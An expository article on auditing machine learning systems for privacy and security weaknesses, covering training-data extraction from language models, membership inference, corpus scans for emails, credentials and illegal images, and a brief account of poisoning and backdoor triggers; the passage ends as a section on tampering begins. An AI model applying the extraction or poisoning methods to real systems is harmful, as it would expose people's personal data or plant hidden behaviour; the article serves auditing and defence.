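# Data-Oriented Analysis for Finding Privacy and Security Weaknesses in Machine Learning Systems

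## What the method is and what each kind of data can show

Data-oriented analysis is a way of finding privacy and security weaknesses in a machine learning system by searching, counting and comparing its training examples, its outputs and the files left over from training. The examples matter because a model gets its behaviour from them. A training program adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs fit the examples. Data-oriented analysis is not an established discipline, and people who do this work mostly publish it as adversarial machine learning, research on privacy attacks or dataset auditing.

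The most direct evidence is the training data, or corpus. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a public text collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found more than 16 million strings formatted like email addresses. Auditors have similarly searched CommonPool, a public set of captioned web images, for identity documents.

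Outputs are whatever the model returns to a query. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used only queries to a language model to obtain one person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address.

Pipeline artefacts are everything else that building or running a model produces, such as a weights file, a log of conversations, or a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from text, so a vocabulary full of whole Korean words suggests that the text contained a lot of Korean.

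Code review, a more familiar way of finding weaknesses, overlaps with this method. By reading the programs, a reviewer can spot a training script that copies patient records into a folder anyone can open. But a model trained with a faultless script may still output a patient's phone number, and code review would miss this because the number was never in the code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes this to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems, which opens them to attacks beyond those that traditional software faces.

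In hand-written adversarial prompting, a tester types inputs meant to make the model misbehave. This is quick, needs no special access, and often finds what a curious user would find. But testers find only what they think to ask for. Twenty failed attempts to extract an address don't give a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many addresses there were to extract. An analyst who starts with 300 addresses from the training text can report the share that the model leaks. Hidden triggers are even harder to find by prompting. A trigger of nine random lower-case letters and digits has about 10^14 possible values, so no one will type it by luck, but the training examples that planted it may be plainly visible in the corpus.

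### Where the approach comes from

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, drew up one of the early threat models, which describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They sorted attacks by the stage of the pipeline. At training time, an attacker reads or alters the training data, or tampers with the learning algorithm. At inference time, when the finished model answers queries, an attacker probes it or feeds it crafted inputs. They charted the inference attacks by the attacker's access (knowledge of the model's internals, sight of its outputs, or a copy of the training data) and by goals such as membership inference and training-data extraction. An analyst can use such a chart to see what someone with a given level of access could find out.

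Papernot and colleagues treated the exposure of data during training as an ordinary access-control problem and left it out. That made sense for training sets on the owner's own servers, but it is outdated for web-scale corpora that anyone can download.

According to *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020), Biggio and Roli sorted attacks in 2018 by what they damage: integrity, availability, or privacy and confidentiality. In October of that year Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, called sorting by pipeline stage and goal "classic" and set it aside. He worked instead from Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for designing secure computer systems, and drew from them two concerns that belong to data-oriented analysis. One is provenance, the ability to trace a model's behaviour back to the data behind it. The other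 is keeping reliable records of compromise, so that defenders can learn how far attackers exploit a weakness in practice. The NIST taxonomy still uses the pipeline stage as one of its five ways of classifying an attack.

*On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, comes closest to stating the approach. Its premise is that a model's standard interface (text in, text out, or an image in and a label out) can obscure structure that explains how the model was trained and how it fails. The thesis examines two settings in which evidence of this structure is an unintended by-product. Training examples that an attacker has tampered with leave a detectable signature in the model's hidden representations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A tokenizer's merge list, the ordered record of which character sequences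 it learned to join, reveals systematic information about the tokenizer's training data.

### Basic terms and error measures

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training examples. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model the text that preceded a target in the training data and checking whether it reproduces the target character for character. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study, planted unique strings, called canaries, in training data and measured their later appearance. Because the planting itself might have caused the effect, the study then used the Enron corpus, several hundred thousand emails between Enron employees that a US regulator had released. Three secrets already in those emails were extractable. The Enron emails have been a standard test bed since, partly because the Pile contains them.

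Poisoning is inserting, editing or removing training examples to change what the trained model does. Papernot and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kearns that a learner can keep its error rate at ε only if the tampered share β of the data satisfies β ≤ ε/(1+ε). For 90% accuracy, β can be at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. This bound concerns overall accuracy, which an attacker may not care about. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor.

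Three measures describe how often a detector or test goes wrong:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of real items that the test flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- The false-positive rate is the share of true negatives that the test wrongly flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).

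The search of the Pile shows how much precision matters. Subramani and colleagues' detectors flagged 16,389,977 strings as email addresses, of which an estimated 12,623,478 were real, based on a hand-checked sample. That is a precision of 77%. The detectors also flagged 1,275,862 strings as US or Canadian phone numbers without a country code, but only an estimated 278,332 were real, a precision of 22%. One false positive was the programming constant 2147483647, which has ten digits and begins with a Dallas area code.

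They did not measure recall, which would have required reading unflagged documents to find what the detectors had missed. So 12.6 million is an estimate of the real addresses among the flagged strings, and the whole Pile could contain more.

A test can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision. Suppose a model was trained on 100 of 10,000 documents, and a test detects 60% of those 100 with a false-positive rate of 5%. It correctly flags 60 documents and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Its precision is 60/555, about 11%, so a single flag from this test is weak evidence that the model was trained on that document.

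Measuring the false-positive rate also requires text that the model was not trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used emails from 2007 that its target models had supposedly not been trained on. Many of these emails turned out to be digests of news articles, which were very likely also in the training data through web scrapes. The researchers filtered out the digests, which would have caused correct detections to be counted as false positives and made the test look worse than it was, and kept 2,000 emails.

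### Four claims about one email address

Suppose a web crawler has copied a clinic's staff page that lists the address j.varga@example.org. Presence is the claim that the address is in a particular corpus. Membership is the claim that a particular model was trained on it. Extractability is the claim that someone can recover it by querying that model, and harm is the claim that someone is worse off as a result. People often infer each claim from the one before it, but each needs its own evidence.

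Checking whether a dataset contains one exact string is easy. Searching for anything that looks like contact details is harder, because ordinary text can have the same format. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) scanned all 1,801,350 lines of WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia text, for contact details from the Enron emails. The scan found 65 strings that looked like email addresses, all of them ordinary text such as "folding@home", and 14 that looked like phone numbers, mostly book numbers. None matched an Enron contact. This shows only that the listed details are absent, and WikiText-103 may well contain other people's contact details.

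Presence does not imply membership because developers process a corpus before they train on it. Preprocessing and deduplication removed some of the original Enron email data from the Pile's version. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts as ground truth only the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both versions. Other developers deliberately remove personal information. Subramani and colleagues note that Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, was filtered and anonymised in this way. Even if J. Varga's page was in the raw crawl, processing may have removed the address before any model was trained on it.

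Text that is in the training data also can't always be extracted from the model. Subramani and colleagues took personal details that they had confirmed by hand in the Pile and prompted Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses exactly, and about 3% of the phone numbers without a country code. The other addresses were not extracted with this procedure, although they were also in the training data. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) sampled 32 random continuations per document from the same model and recovered the exact address for 26.7% of 300 documents. He then repeated the queries with an unrelated prefix to identify addresses that the model produces in any context. Excluding those addresses left 21.3%.

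Whether data can be extracted also depends on the version of the model. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that overlapping text in later training data strongly influences which email addresses a model outputs. An update may therefore make a previously unextractable address extractable, even if the update did not involve that address.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model can produce an address that was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected sequences that a model completed word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had survived in the data as near-duplicates, and others were simple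 patterns such as counting. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, cut the figure to about 1%. Liu and colleagues therefore call a sequence "extractable" only if the model completes it and the analyst can prove that it was in the training data.

Email addresses are especially easy to guess. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) gave a language model a person's name, the email domain and five example addresses from the same domain. The model got 37% of the addresses right, while a simple rule that applied common naming patterns got 47%.

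*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly all reported leakage to guessing of this kind. The study measured how much of each target already appeared in the prompt, as a fraction of the target's length. This overlap averaged 0.90 for email addresses that the study's largest model recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. With only low-overlap prompts, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages tested.

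That seems to contradict Maricato, but I wouldn't read it as a refutation.

 

Maricato's unrelated prefix rules out addresses that the model emits everywhere, but not those it can guess from the owner's name in the right prefix, so some of the 21.3% may be guesses. The overlap filter discards memorised addresses along with the guesses, because addresses usually appear beside their owners' names. The models and corpora also differ, and the Pile holds several copies of the Enron emails, which makes them easier to memorise. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran their best name-only prompt on addresses absent from the training corpus. Accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, so most of that small leak depended on the training data.

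Whether extracting an address causes harm is a separate question. Huang and colleagues point out that when the training data is public, an attacker who needs the preceding text to extract an address must first find the page, which already shows the address. Extraction adds little risk for J. Varga, whose employer publishes the address, but it could be serious for someone who took an address offline after a stalker found it, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two people.

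A model can also harm privacy without anyone extracting data from it. MIT's course notes *Data Privacy and Security* give the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has HIV. *Position* (2025) reviews 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and argues that memorisation has received disproportionate attention, and that the most pressing harms come from other areas, such as data collection, leaks from the context a model is given, and autonomous agents.

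### Choosing a procedure

What an analyst can claim depends mostly on what the analyst holds.

| What the analyst holds | Procedure | Claims it can support | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corpus | Search for patterns, check a sample by hand, look for tampered examples | Presence; membership only with a record of what the training run read | Counting look-alike strings; forgetting the filters between corpus and training |
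| Open weights | Score candidate texts, prompt with known prefixes, inspect hidden representations | Membership, as a probability; extractability, given separate proof of membership | Taking a good guess for a memory |
| Query access with probabilities | Compare the model's probabilities for candidate texts and for similar texts outside the training data | Membership, as a probability; extractability, given separate proof of membership | Using comparison texts that differ in date or topic |
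| Query access without probabilities | Sample many answers and compare them with known text | Extractability, given separate proof of membership; weak evidence of membership | Reading a few failed queries as safety |
| Released files only | Read the tokenizer's vocabulary and merge list | Membership of broad kinds of data, such as languages, in the tokenizer's training | Assuming that the model and its tokenizer learned from the same data |
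| Logs | Search for identifiers and trace each one to a user, a retrieved document or the model | Presence in the logs; disclosure to a particular recipient, which is evidence towards harm | Blaming the model for text that a user pasted in |

The error about comparison texts has undermined much published work. WikiMIA, a common benchmark for membership tests, takes its members from Wikipedia articles on older events and its non-members from articles on newer ones. Maricato trained a classifier on word counts, without querying the model, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A membership test that scores 0.9 on WikiMIA may only be distinguishing older events from newer ones.

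Without probabilities, the analyst has only generated text to work with. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a membership test that gives the model the start of a document, samples several continuations, and scores how closely they match the real remainder. The test assumes that the match is closer for training documents. Maricato tried a similar score on Pile documents, with members and non-members from the same distribution. Adding it to a text-only classifier raised the AUC by 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the score is close to useless for judging membership across a whole collection. But he also recovered the email addresses by sampling, which is why the same access has a higher rating in the table for extractability than for membership.

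### A hospital's assistant

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight language model (continues its training) on 40,000 discharge letters and connects it to a store of documents it can consult when answering. Staff query the model through a web page. The hospital asks an analyst whether the system leaks patient data.

The analyst has the fine-tuning letters, the weights and the logs, but probably not the original training data, because the sources of training data are undisclosed for most leading systems (*Beyond Data Privacy*, 2025). The analyst can therefore give firm answers about the letters but only tentative ones about everything the base model learned earlier.

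The analyst defines the threat model before starting any analysis. In a similar case from MIT, a hospital releases a patient-risk model for download. The attacker has the model's full weights, as well as medical data from other institutions, but cannot access the hospital's own records or earlier checkpoints of the model. If the assistant stays behind a staff login, the attacker can only query it. If the hospital plans to share the assistant's weights with a partner, the analyst has to test against an attacker who has them.

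The analyst scans the letters first, because every later step depends on the resulting list of names, phone numbers and record numbers. The analyst then checks a sample of the hits to estimate precision and reads perhaps 200 random letters in full to estimate recall. If the scan caught 135 of the 150 phone numbers found by reading, its recall for phone numbers is 90%. The analyst also checks who could have added text to the training set. If it includes messages from a public patient portal as well as letters by staff, an outsider could have planted text, so the analyst would add a search for poisoned examples.

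Next, the analyst compares the letters with the record of files read during the training run. This shows which letters were in the training data at least as well as any statistical test could.

The analyst checks the logs third, before any experiment on the model, because a disclosure that has already happened is an incident and may trigger legal deadlines. The analyst searches the assistant's answers for items on the list and traces each match to its source. A phone number did not leak from training if a nurse typed it earlier in the conversation or it came from a retrieved letter, though a number from a letter may still have reached someone with no right to see it.

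The analyst next tests extraction with the document store disconnected, so that anything recovered must come from the model. Suppose the analyst picks 500 phone numbers from the letters, prompts with the text before each one, and gets 14 back exactly. Three also appear when the prompt comes from another patient's letter, and two more come out of the base model, which never saw the letters. Excluding these five leaves 9 of 500, or 1.8%, and a check for digits already visible in the prompts may lower the rate further. Even if none had come back, the true rate could be above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, no hits in n independent trials puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n, here 0.6%, and this limit applies only to this way of prompting. The analyst then reconnects the store and repeats the queries. New hits point to retrieval, and the remedy for those is to correct the document access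 permissions, since retraining the model would not help.

Whether to test membership from the outside depends on where the letters come from. If they come from every ward, knowing that a person's letter was among them reveals little beyond a hospital stay. If they all come from an HIV clinic, it reveals the diagnosis, and the test is necessary even if the extraction test found no leaks. The hospital can build a comparison group that most outsiders lack, using letters from the same clinic and months that it kept out of training at random. The analyst should report results for each patient as well as the average. Maricato cites work by Knolle and colleagues on medical classifiers in which attacks did barely better than chance on average, but a minority of records were highly vulnerable.

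The tokenizer is a lower priority. If the hospital kept the one that came with the base model, its vocabulary was fixed before fine-tuning and contains no information about the patients.

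## Auditing a training corpus for personal data, credentials and illegal images

The hospital's analyst could scan all 40,000 letters and read 200 of them in full. A web corpus can hold billions of documents, so its auditor usually has to estimate the contents from a search and a limited amount of reading. The result is a claim of presence with a number attached. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the corpus, or take all of it if the detector is fast enough.
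2. Run a detector. Pattern detectors look for strings with a certain shape, such as ten digits grouped like a phone number. Entity recognition uses a trained model to find things with no fixed shape, such as people's names.
3. Check a random selection of the hits by hand to estimate precision and, if possible, read some unflagged documents to estimate recall.
4. Correct the number of hits for both kinds of error.
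5. Scale the corrected number up to the whole corpus, with an interval for sampling error.
6. Trace confirmed items back to the web pages they came from.

The corrected count in step 4 is hits × precision ÷ recall. If a detector flags 10,000 strings with 80% precision, about 8,000 of them are real. If its recall is 90%, those 8,000 are 90% of the total, so the total is about 8,900. Audits often have a decent estimate of precision but no estimate of recall.

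### What detectors miss

Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for detecting personal data, combines pattern matching with entity recognition. Its performance depends on the text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran it on transcripts of maths lessons, where it found up to 78.1% of the personal details. Its precision was only 0.23 to 0.25, because maths lessons contain many numbers that look like identifiers. Several large language models had similar recall on the same transcripts with far fewer false positives.

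Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing what a detector missed. Larson and Leach (2026) could measure it in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* because a team of nine had gone through the entire dataset by hand. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which researchers use to train and test document classifiers. The team found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach compared four detectors with the hand annotations on 1,773 documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%.

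The four detectors had no way to look for seven of the 11 kinds of information that the team recorded. Larson and Leach wanted to count home addresses but not office addresses, and the detectors couldn't distinguish the two. Larson and Leach also excluded names, because names are on every letterhead in the collection and most are harmless. An auditor has to settle such definitions before counting, because they can change the total more than a detector's mistakes do.

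The numbers were also unevenly spread. In an earlier sample of pages labelled as résumés, 7.7% contained a Social Security number, compared with at most 0.6% of pages across the whole dataset. A random sample of 1,000 pages would therefore include at most about six with a Social Security number, too few for a useful estimate, while 1,000 random résumés would include about 77. For this reason, auditors often draw a stratified sample by dividing the corpus into categories, called strata, and taking a fixed number of items from each.

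### Email addresses in the Pile

Subramani and colleagues checked their detections in the Pile this way. They considered tools like Presidio too slow for a corpus of this size, so they wrote patterns instead, with extra rules to exclude lookalikes. A phone number must have a valid area code and can't closely follow a word such as "isbn" or "patent". The rules also discard placeholders such as 1234567890 and the first ten digits of pi. Precision for phone numbers averaged about 0.3 with these rules, compared with nearly 0 for WIMBD, an older set of patterns.

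The audit grouped the Pile's 22 smaller collections into five strata: academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous. For each kind of personal information, it checked 250 hits from its own detectors, spread over the strata.

A stratified sample needs reweighting, because a stratum's share of the checks usually differs from its share of the corpus. Suppose a detector flags 900,000 strings in web pages and 100,000 in academic papers, and the auditor checks 50 of each. If 35 of the web hits and 45 of the academic hits are real, the weighted precision is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%, which gives an estimate of 720,000 real items. The raw precision of 80 out of 100 would give 800,000. That estimate is less accurate because web pages, which have the lower precision, hold nine-tenths of the hits but got only half of the checks.

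Subramani and colleagues report 483 real items for the Pile but don't break them down by kind. The breakdown can be inferred from their reproduction percentages. For example, the percentages for email addresses correspond to whole numbers of addresses only if the sample contained 214 real ones. The four group sizes inferred this way add up to exactly 483.

| Kind of information | Hits in the Pile | Real among 250 checked (inferred) | Raw precision (inferred) | Weighted precision | Reproduced by Pythia-6.9B (inferred) |
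|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16,389,977 | 214 | 85.6% | 77.0% | 42 of 214 |
| IP address | 7,801,628 | 127 | 50.8% | 56.5% | 18 of 127 |
| Phone number | 1,275,862 | 61 | 24.4% | 21.8% | 2 of 61 |
| Phone number with +1 | 172,326 | 81 | 32.4% | 16.8% | 4 of 81 |

Without the weights, the estimate for email addresses would have been about 14.0 million instead of 12.6 million. The estimate for phone numbers with a country code would have almost doubled, from 29,000 to 56,000.

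Subramani and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these counts. If the 250 email checks were a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, giving a range of 11.8 to 13.5 million addresses. The true margin may well be wider, because the stratum with most of the hits may have had only a fraction of the checks.

Apart from that sampling error, the 12.6 million is also a lower bound, because the patterns can miss addresses. For example, they can't find one written as "name at example dot org", which has no @ sign. With a recall of 90%, the Pile would contain 14.0 million addresses, and with 70% it would contain 18.0 million. Subramani and colleagues didn't measure recall, partly to protect privacy, since reading enough whole documents would take a large team and every member would see other people's private details.

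The memorisation test described earlier used these 483 confirmed items. Its 19.6% reproduction rate for email addresses is 42 of 214, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 25%. The number of addresses reproduced rises with model size, from 5 for the smallest model tested (160 million parameters) to 42 for the two largest. The counts for phone numbers are too small to show a trend: reproducing one more number without a country code would have raised Pythia-6.9B's rate from 3.3% to 4.9%.

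The study also scores partial matches, with a measure called ParrotScore:

ParrotScore = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the true string)

The edit distance is the number of single-character changes that turn the model's output into the true string. Average scores for email addresses were above 0.3 for every model, but this is hard to interpret without a control because email addresses resemble each other. A model that outputs josh@mail.com when the true address is anna@mail.com scores 0.69 with only the domain right, so the exact matches are better evidence.

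The product of 12.6 million and 19.6%, about 2.5 million, is not a sound estimate of how many email addresses Pythia-6.9B leaks. The 12.6 million counts occurrences, and one person's address can occur thousands of times in an archive of emails. The 19.6% comes from the unweighted sample, and the rate may differ considerably between an email archive and a collection of research papers. The rate also applies only when the tester already has the text that precedes the address. A sound estimate would start from a list of distinct addresses, draw a random sample from it, and subtract those that the model could produce without having seen them in training.

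### Résumés and faces in CommonPool

CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Its curators collected the links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and users download the images themselves. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the official small version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the list.

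To find résumés, the researchers first extracted the text from the images with optical character recognition (OCR). They had tried four OCR programs on 100 images and chosen the best, which recovered 68% of the words. They then searched the extracted text for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter". This gave 3,770 hits, and they could download the images for 3,634 of them. They looked at each image and removed any that were illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, which left 805. Finally, they searched for the people online and matched 168 of the résumés. They accepted a match only if a public profile or news article had the same name and shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

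The other 637 may be genuine too, since many people have no public profile. Based on this sample, all of CommonPool contains an estimated 805,000 images of legible résumés that don't look fake, including about 168,000 whose owners a stranger could confirm as real people.

A different random 0.1% sample would have contained a slightly different number. When items are rare and independent, their count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The square root of 168 is about 13, so 1.96 standard deviations either side of 168 gives a range of 143 to 193. Multiplying by 1,000 to scale up to the full corpus gives a plain 95% interval of 143,000 to 193,000.

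Hong and colleagues give a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, because they applied a Bonferroni correction. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so with three such intervals, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 15%. The correction divides the 5% among the intervals, which leaves each of the three with a 1.67% chance of missing and raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. This gives 137,000 to 199,000, and the remaining difference is probably due to rounding outward. They don't state how many intervals they corrected for, but three fits all the intervals they publish. The correction is useful for an auditor who reports several counts and wants all the intervals to hold at once, but it isn't needed for a single count.

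Both intervals account only for sampling error. OCR missed some words, the keywords were in English, and a search of the captions found about 14,000 more candidates that nobody had time to check. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so people who downloaded CommonPool soon after its release in 2023 probably got more résumés. 136,000 is therefore a cautious minimum for the number of images. The number of people is smaller, because 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image host.

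CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by running a face detector over the images, and the download program blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off. In the curators' own evaluation, the detector had a recall of 90.5%. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images to look for missed faces. Rekognition detected faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. Hong and colleagues checked these by hand and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. At that rate, CommonPool would contain about 109 million images with real faces that the curators' detector missed, with a corrected interval of 100 to 119 million.

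With a second detector, they had to inspect only 1,445 images instead of 100,000. They could not find faces that both detectors missed, so the result is another lower bound. It also leaves out about 1,500 images in which the first detector found at least one face but Rekognition found more. However, most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. The 100 million is therefore a good measure of how often the blurring fails, but not of how many people someone could identify. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

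An image file can also carry hidden metadata, such as where the picture was taken. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. Hong and colleagues extracted the field again for 5,000 of them and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. Scaled up to the whole of CommonPool, that would be roughly 29 million images. A search of captions and visible text would not find any of them.

The résumés' links rarely showed who first uploaded them, because about four-fifths of the 168 came from the image servers of Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, which often host copies. The Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had records for only 70 of the 168 links. Tracing worked better for a military document showing a Social Security number, which led back to a social media account with the same name as the person in it. But CommonPool had taken the image from a different site, so deleting the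 original post would not have removed it from the dataset.

### Working passwords and keys in Common Crawl

An auditor can test whether passwords and API keys (codes that programs use to log in to online services) work, which sets them apart from phone numbers. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan by the company Truffle Security of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which contains 2.67 billion web pages. The company's scanner, TruffleHog, searches for strings shaped like credentials and tries each one on the service it belongs to. This scan kept only the credentials that worked, and it found 11,908 of them on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand.

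The login test raises precision to nearly 100% for the claim that a credential worked on the day of the scan, because a pattern alone can't separate a real key from a made-up example in a tutorial. The test also lowers recall, since it discards real keys that their owners have since revoked and any credential that TruffleHog can't verify. Leon notes that unverified strings resembling secrets were far more numerous. After the scan, Truffle Security helped service providers revoke or replace several thousand of the keys, so the same scan of the same archive would now find fewer working keys.

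The scan covered the entire archive, so its count has no sampling error. The number of distinct secrets, 11,908, is the better measure of how many credentials need replacing, but the number of pages matters more for memorisation, because models memorise repeated text more easily. In this archive, 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, and one WalkScore key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

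Despite the title, the company scanned only the Common Crawl archive and didn't query DeepSeek or any other model for the keys. Leon describes DeepSeek as trained on Common Crawl, but the scan shows only that the keys are in the archive. Whether they were in a particular model's training data and whether they can be extracted from that model would each need a separate test.

Leon's own concern is that coding assistants often advise programmers to write keys directly into their code. He suspects that they learned this habit from pages like these, though he acknowledges that fine-tuning and other data also shape the advice. The login test doesn't help with this question, because a model can learn the habit as well from a fake key in a tutorial as from a working one. Testing his explanation would require counting both kinds of key and comparing models trained with and without such pages.

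### Known illegal images in LAION-5B

Most auditors cannot check suspected images of child sexual abuse by hand, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. Instead, they compute a short code called a hash from each file and compare it with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations keep for images already confirmed as illegal. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so it misses an image that has been resized. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is based on what the image looks like and usually still matches after resizing, with a small risk of matching a different picture.

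The Stanford Internet Observatory used both in December 2023 on LAION-5B, a list of about 5 billion image links that overlaps substantially with CommonPool. The investigation, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also used image classifiers and searches for pictures similar to those already found. According to 404 Media, the researchers found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The remaining images may also be illegal, so the precision can't be calculated from these two numbers.

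The random sampling that worked for résumés is nearly useless for images this rare. With 3,226 among 5 billion, a 0.1% sample would contain about three. Hash matching can cover a whole collection, but it finds only images already on a list, so it misses new images and old ones that no organisation has come across.

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the researchers had checked only some of the files, and concluded that the dataset probably contained thousands more illegal images. The true total is very likely higher than the count, but the estimate of "thousands more" depends on the unchecked files resembling the checked ones. If the researchers started with the files most likely to be illegal, a smaller share of the rest would be illegal.

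Anti-abuse researchers had thought that image generators produced abuse images by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). Finding abuse images in LAION-5B raised a second possible explanation, that the models had learned from such images directly. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had been trained on parts of LAION-5B, but the number of illegal images found doesn't alone show which of them were in those parts or how much they contributed to what the model can do.

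LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. In an announcement quoted by 404 Media, LAION said it had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from its partners, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The total is lower than the 3,226 suspected images, but the two numbers come from different procedures, so the difference doesn't show that about 1,000 illegal images remain or that those images were harmless. LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, claimed only that the new version had no links to suspected material known to LAION's partners, and matching against a hash list can't support a broader claim. The new release doesn't change copies that people had already downloaded, and an auditor of an overlapping dataset such as CommonPool would have to run the matching again.

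### Sensitive details in Japanese text

Patterns for North American phone numbers and searches for English keywords are of little use on a Japanese corpus. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, looked for a category of information defined by Japan's privacy law that includes a person's medical history, disabilities, criminal record, race and creed. Pattern matching can't identify it, because the text must contain both an identifiable person and a sensitive fact about that person. The law protects such facts even if they are already public, but it doesn't cover people who have died, so whether a detection is correct may depend on whether a patient is still alive.

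The audit began with 2.61 million web texts, and entity recognition narrowed these to the 1.06 million that contained a name. Two small language models, Swallow and Gemma, then screened these texts, and 2,373 passed both. A larger model, with some manual correction, reduced these to 1,216. Two people checked the 954 texts in the largest categories and judged about 90% of the labels correct.

The final set of 1,216 texts understates the number of sensitive texts in the sample. Minamoto and colleagues were building training data for a classifier, so they preferred clean examples to a complete set. They also checked 100 hits from each of the earlier filters, which allows a better estimate. Gemma alone flagged 72,262 texts, and 11 of the 100 checked were sensitive, so about 7,900 of them were probably sensitive. The interval is wide, roughly 4,500 to 13,500, because the check was small. Even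 so, the final set probably contains less than a third of the sensitive texts that Gemma found, and Gemma will have missed others.

ModernBERT, the best of the classifiers they trained on this data, scored above 0.95 for both precision and recall in cross-validation, where a model trains on part of the data and is tested on the rest. They then ran it on the 1.06 million texts with names, excluding those in the dataset, and two people checked samples of the texts it flagged. Fewer than half were actually sensitive. Most of the others were texts on a related topic, such as a page about care for disabled people that happened to name someone.

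Part of the drop may come from the rarity of sensitive texts in the corpus, as in the earlier example of a membership test. A classifier that catches 90% of sensitive texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would have a precision of 95% on the training data, where one text in ten was sensitive, but only 15% in a corpus where one in 1,000 is. The test data was also unusually easy. Its negative examples were texts that both small models had rejected, so it contained few of the borderline pages that are common in a real corpus. An auditor should measure precision on hits from the corpus itself rather than rely on the detector's test score.

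The manual check also has some error. The two annotators judged the same 50 texts that one of the simpler classifiers had labelled as revealing a disability. One agreed with 24% of the labels and the other with 40%. Reporting both figures, or having a third person settle the disagreements, is better than relying on one annotator's figure.

Speed also limits the choice of detector. Minamoto and colleagues estimate that ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight GPUs to process the full corpus of 184 million texts, while a simpler classifier based on word frequencies could finish within a day on eight CPU cores. They suggest using the fast classifier to find texts on sensitive topics and a stronger model to judge the texts it selects. This procedure would still miss texts without a name, including one that identifies a patient only by a home address.

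## Finding training data that has been tampered with

Most of the personal details and passwords in web corpora got there by accident, but an outsider can also change training examples on purpose. An analyst can measure how much of a corpus an outsider could have changed, and can search for examples that someone did change. A corpus can be vulnerable even if no one has tampered with it, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the corpus is secure.

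Tampering can damage privacy as well as security. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned records can make a model leak other people's records, including ones the attacker has never seen.

### How much of a corpus an outsider could change

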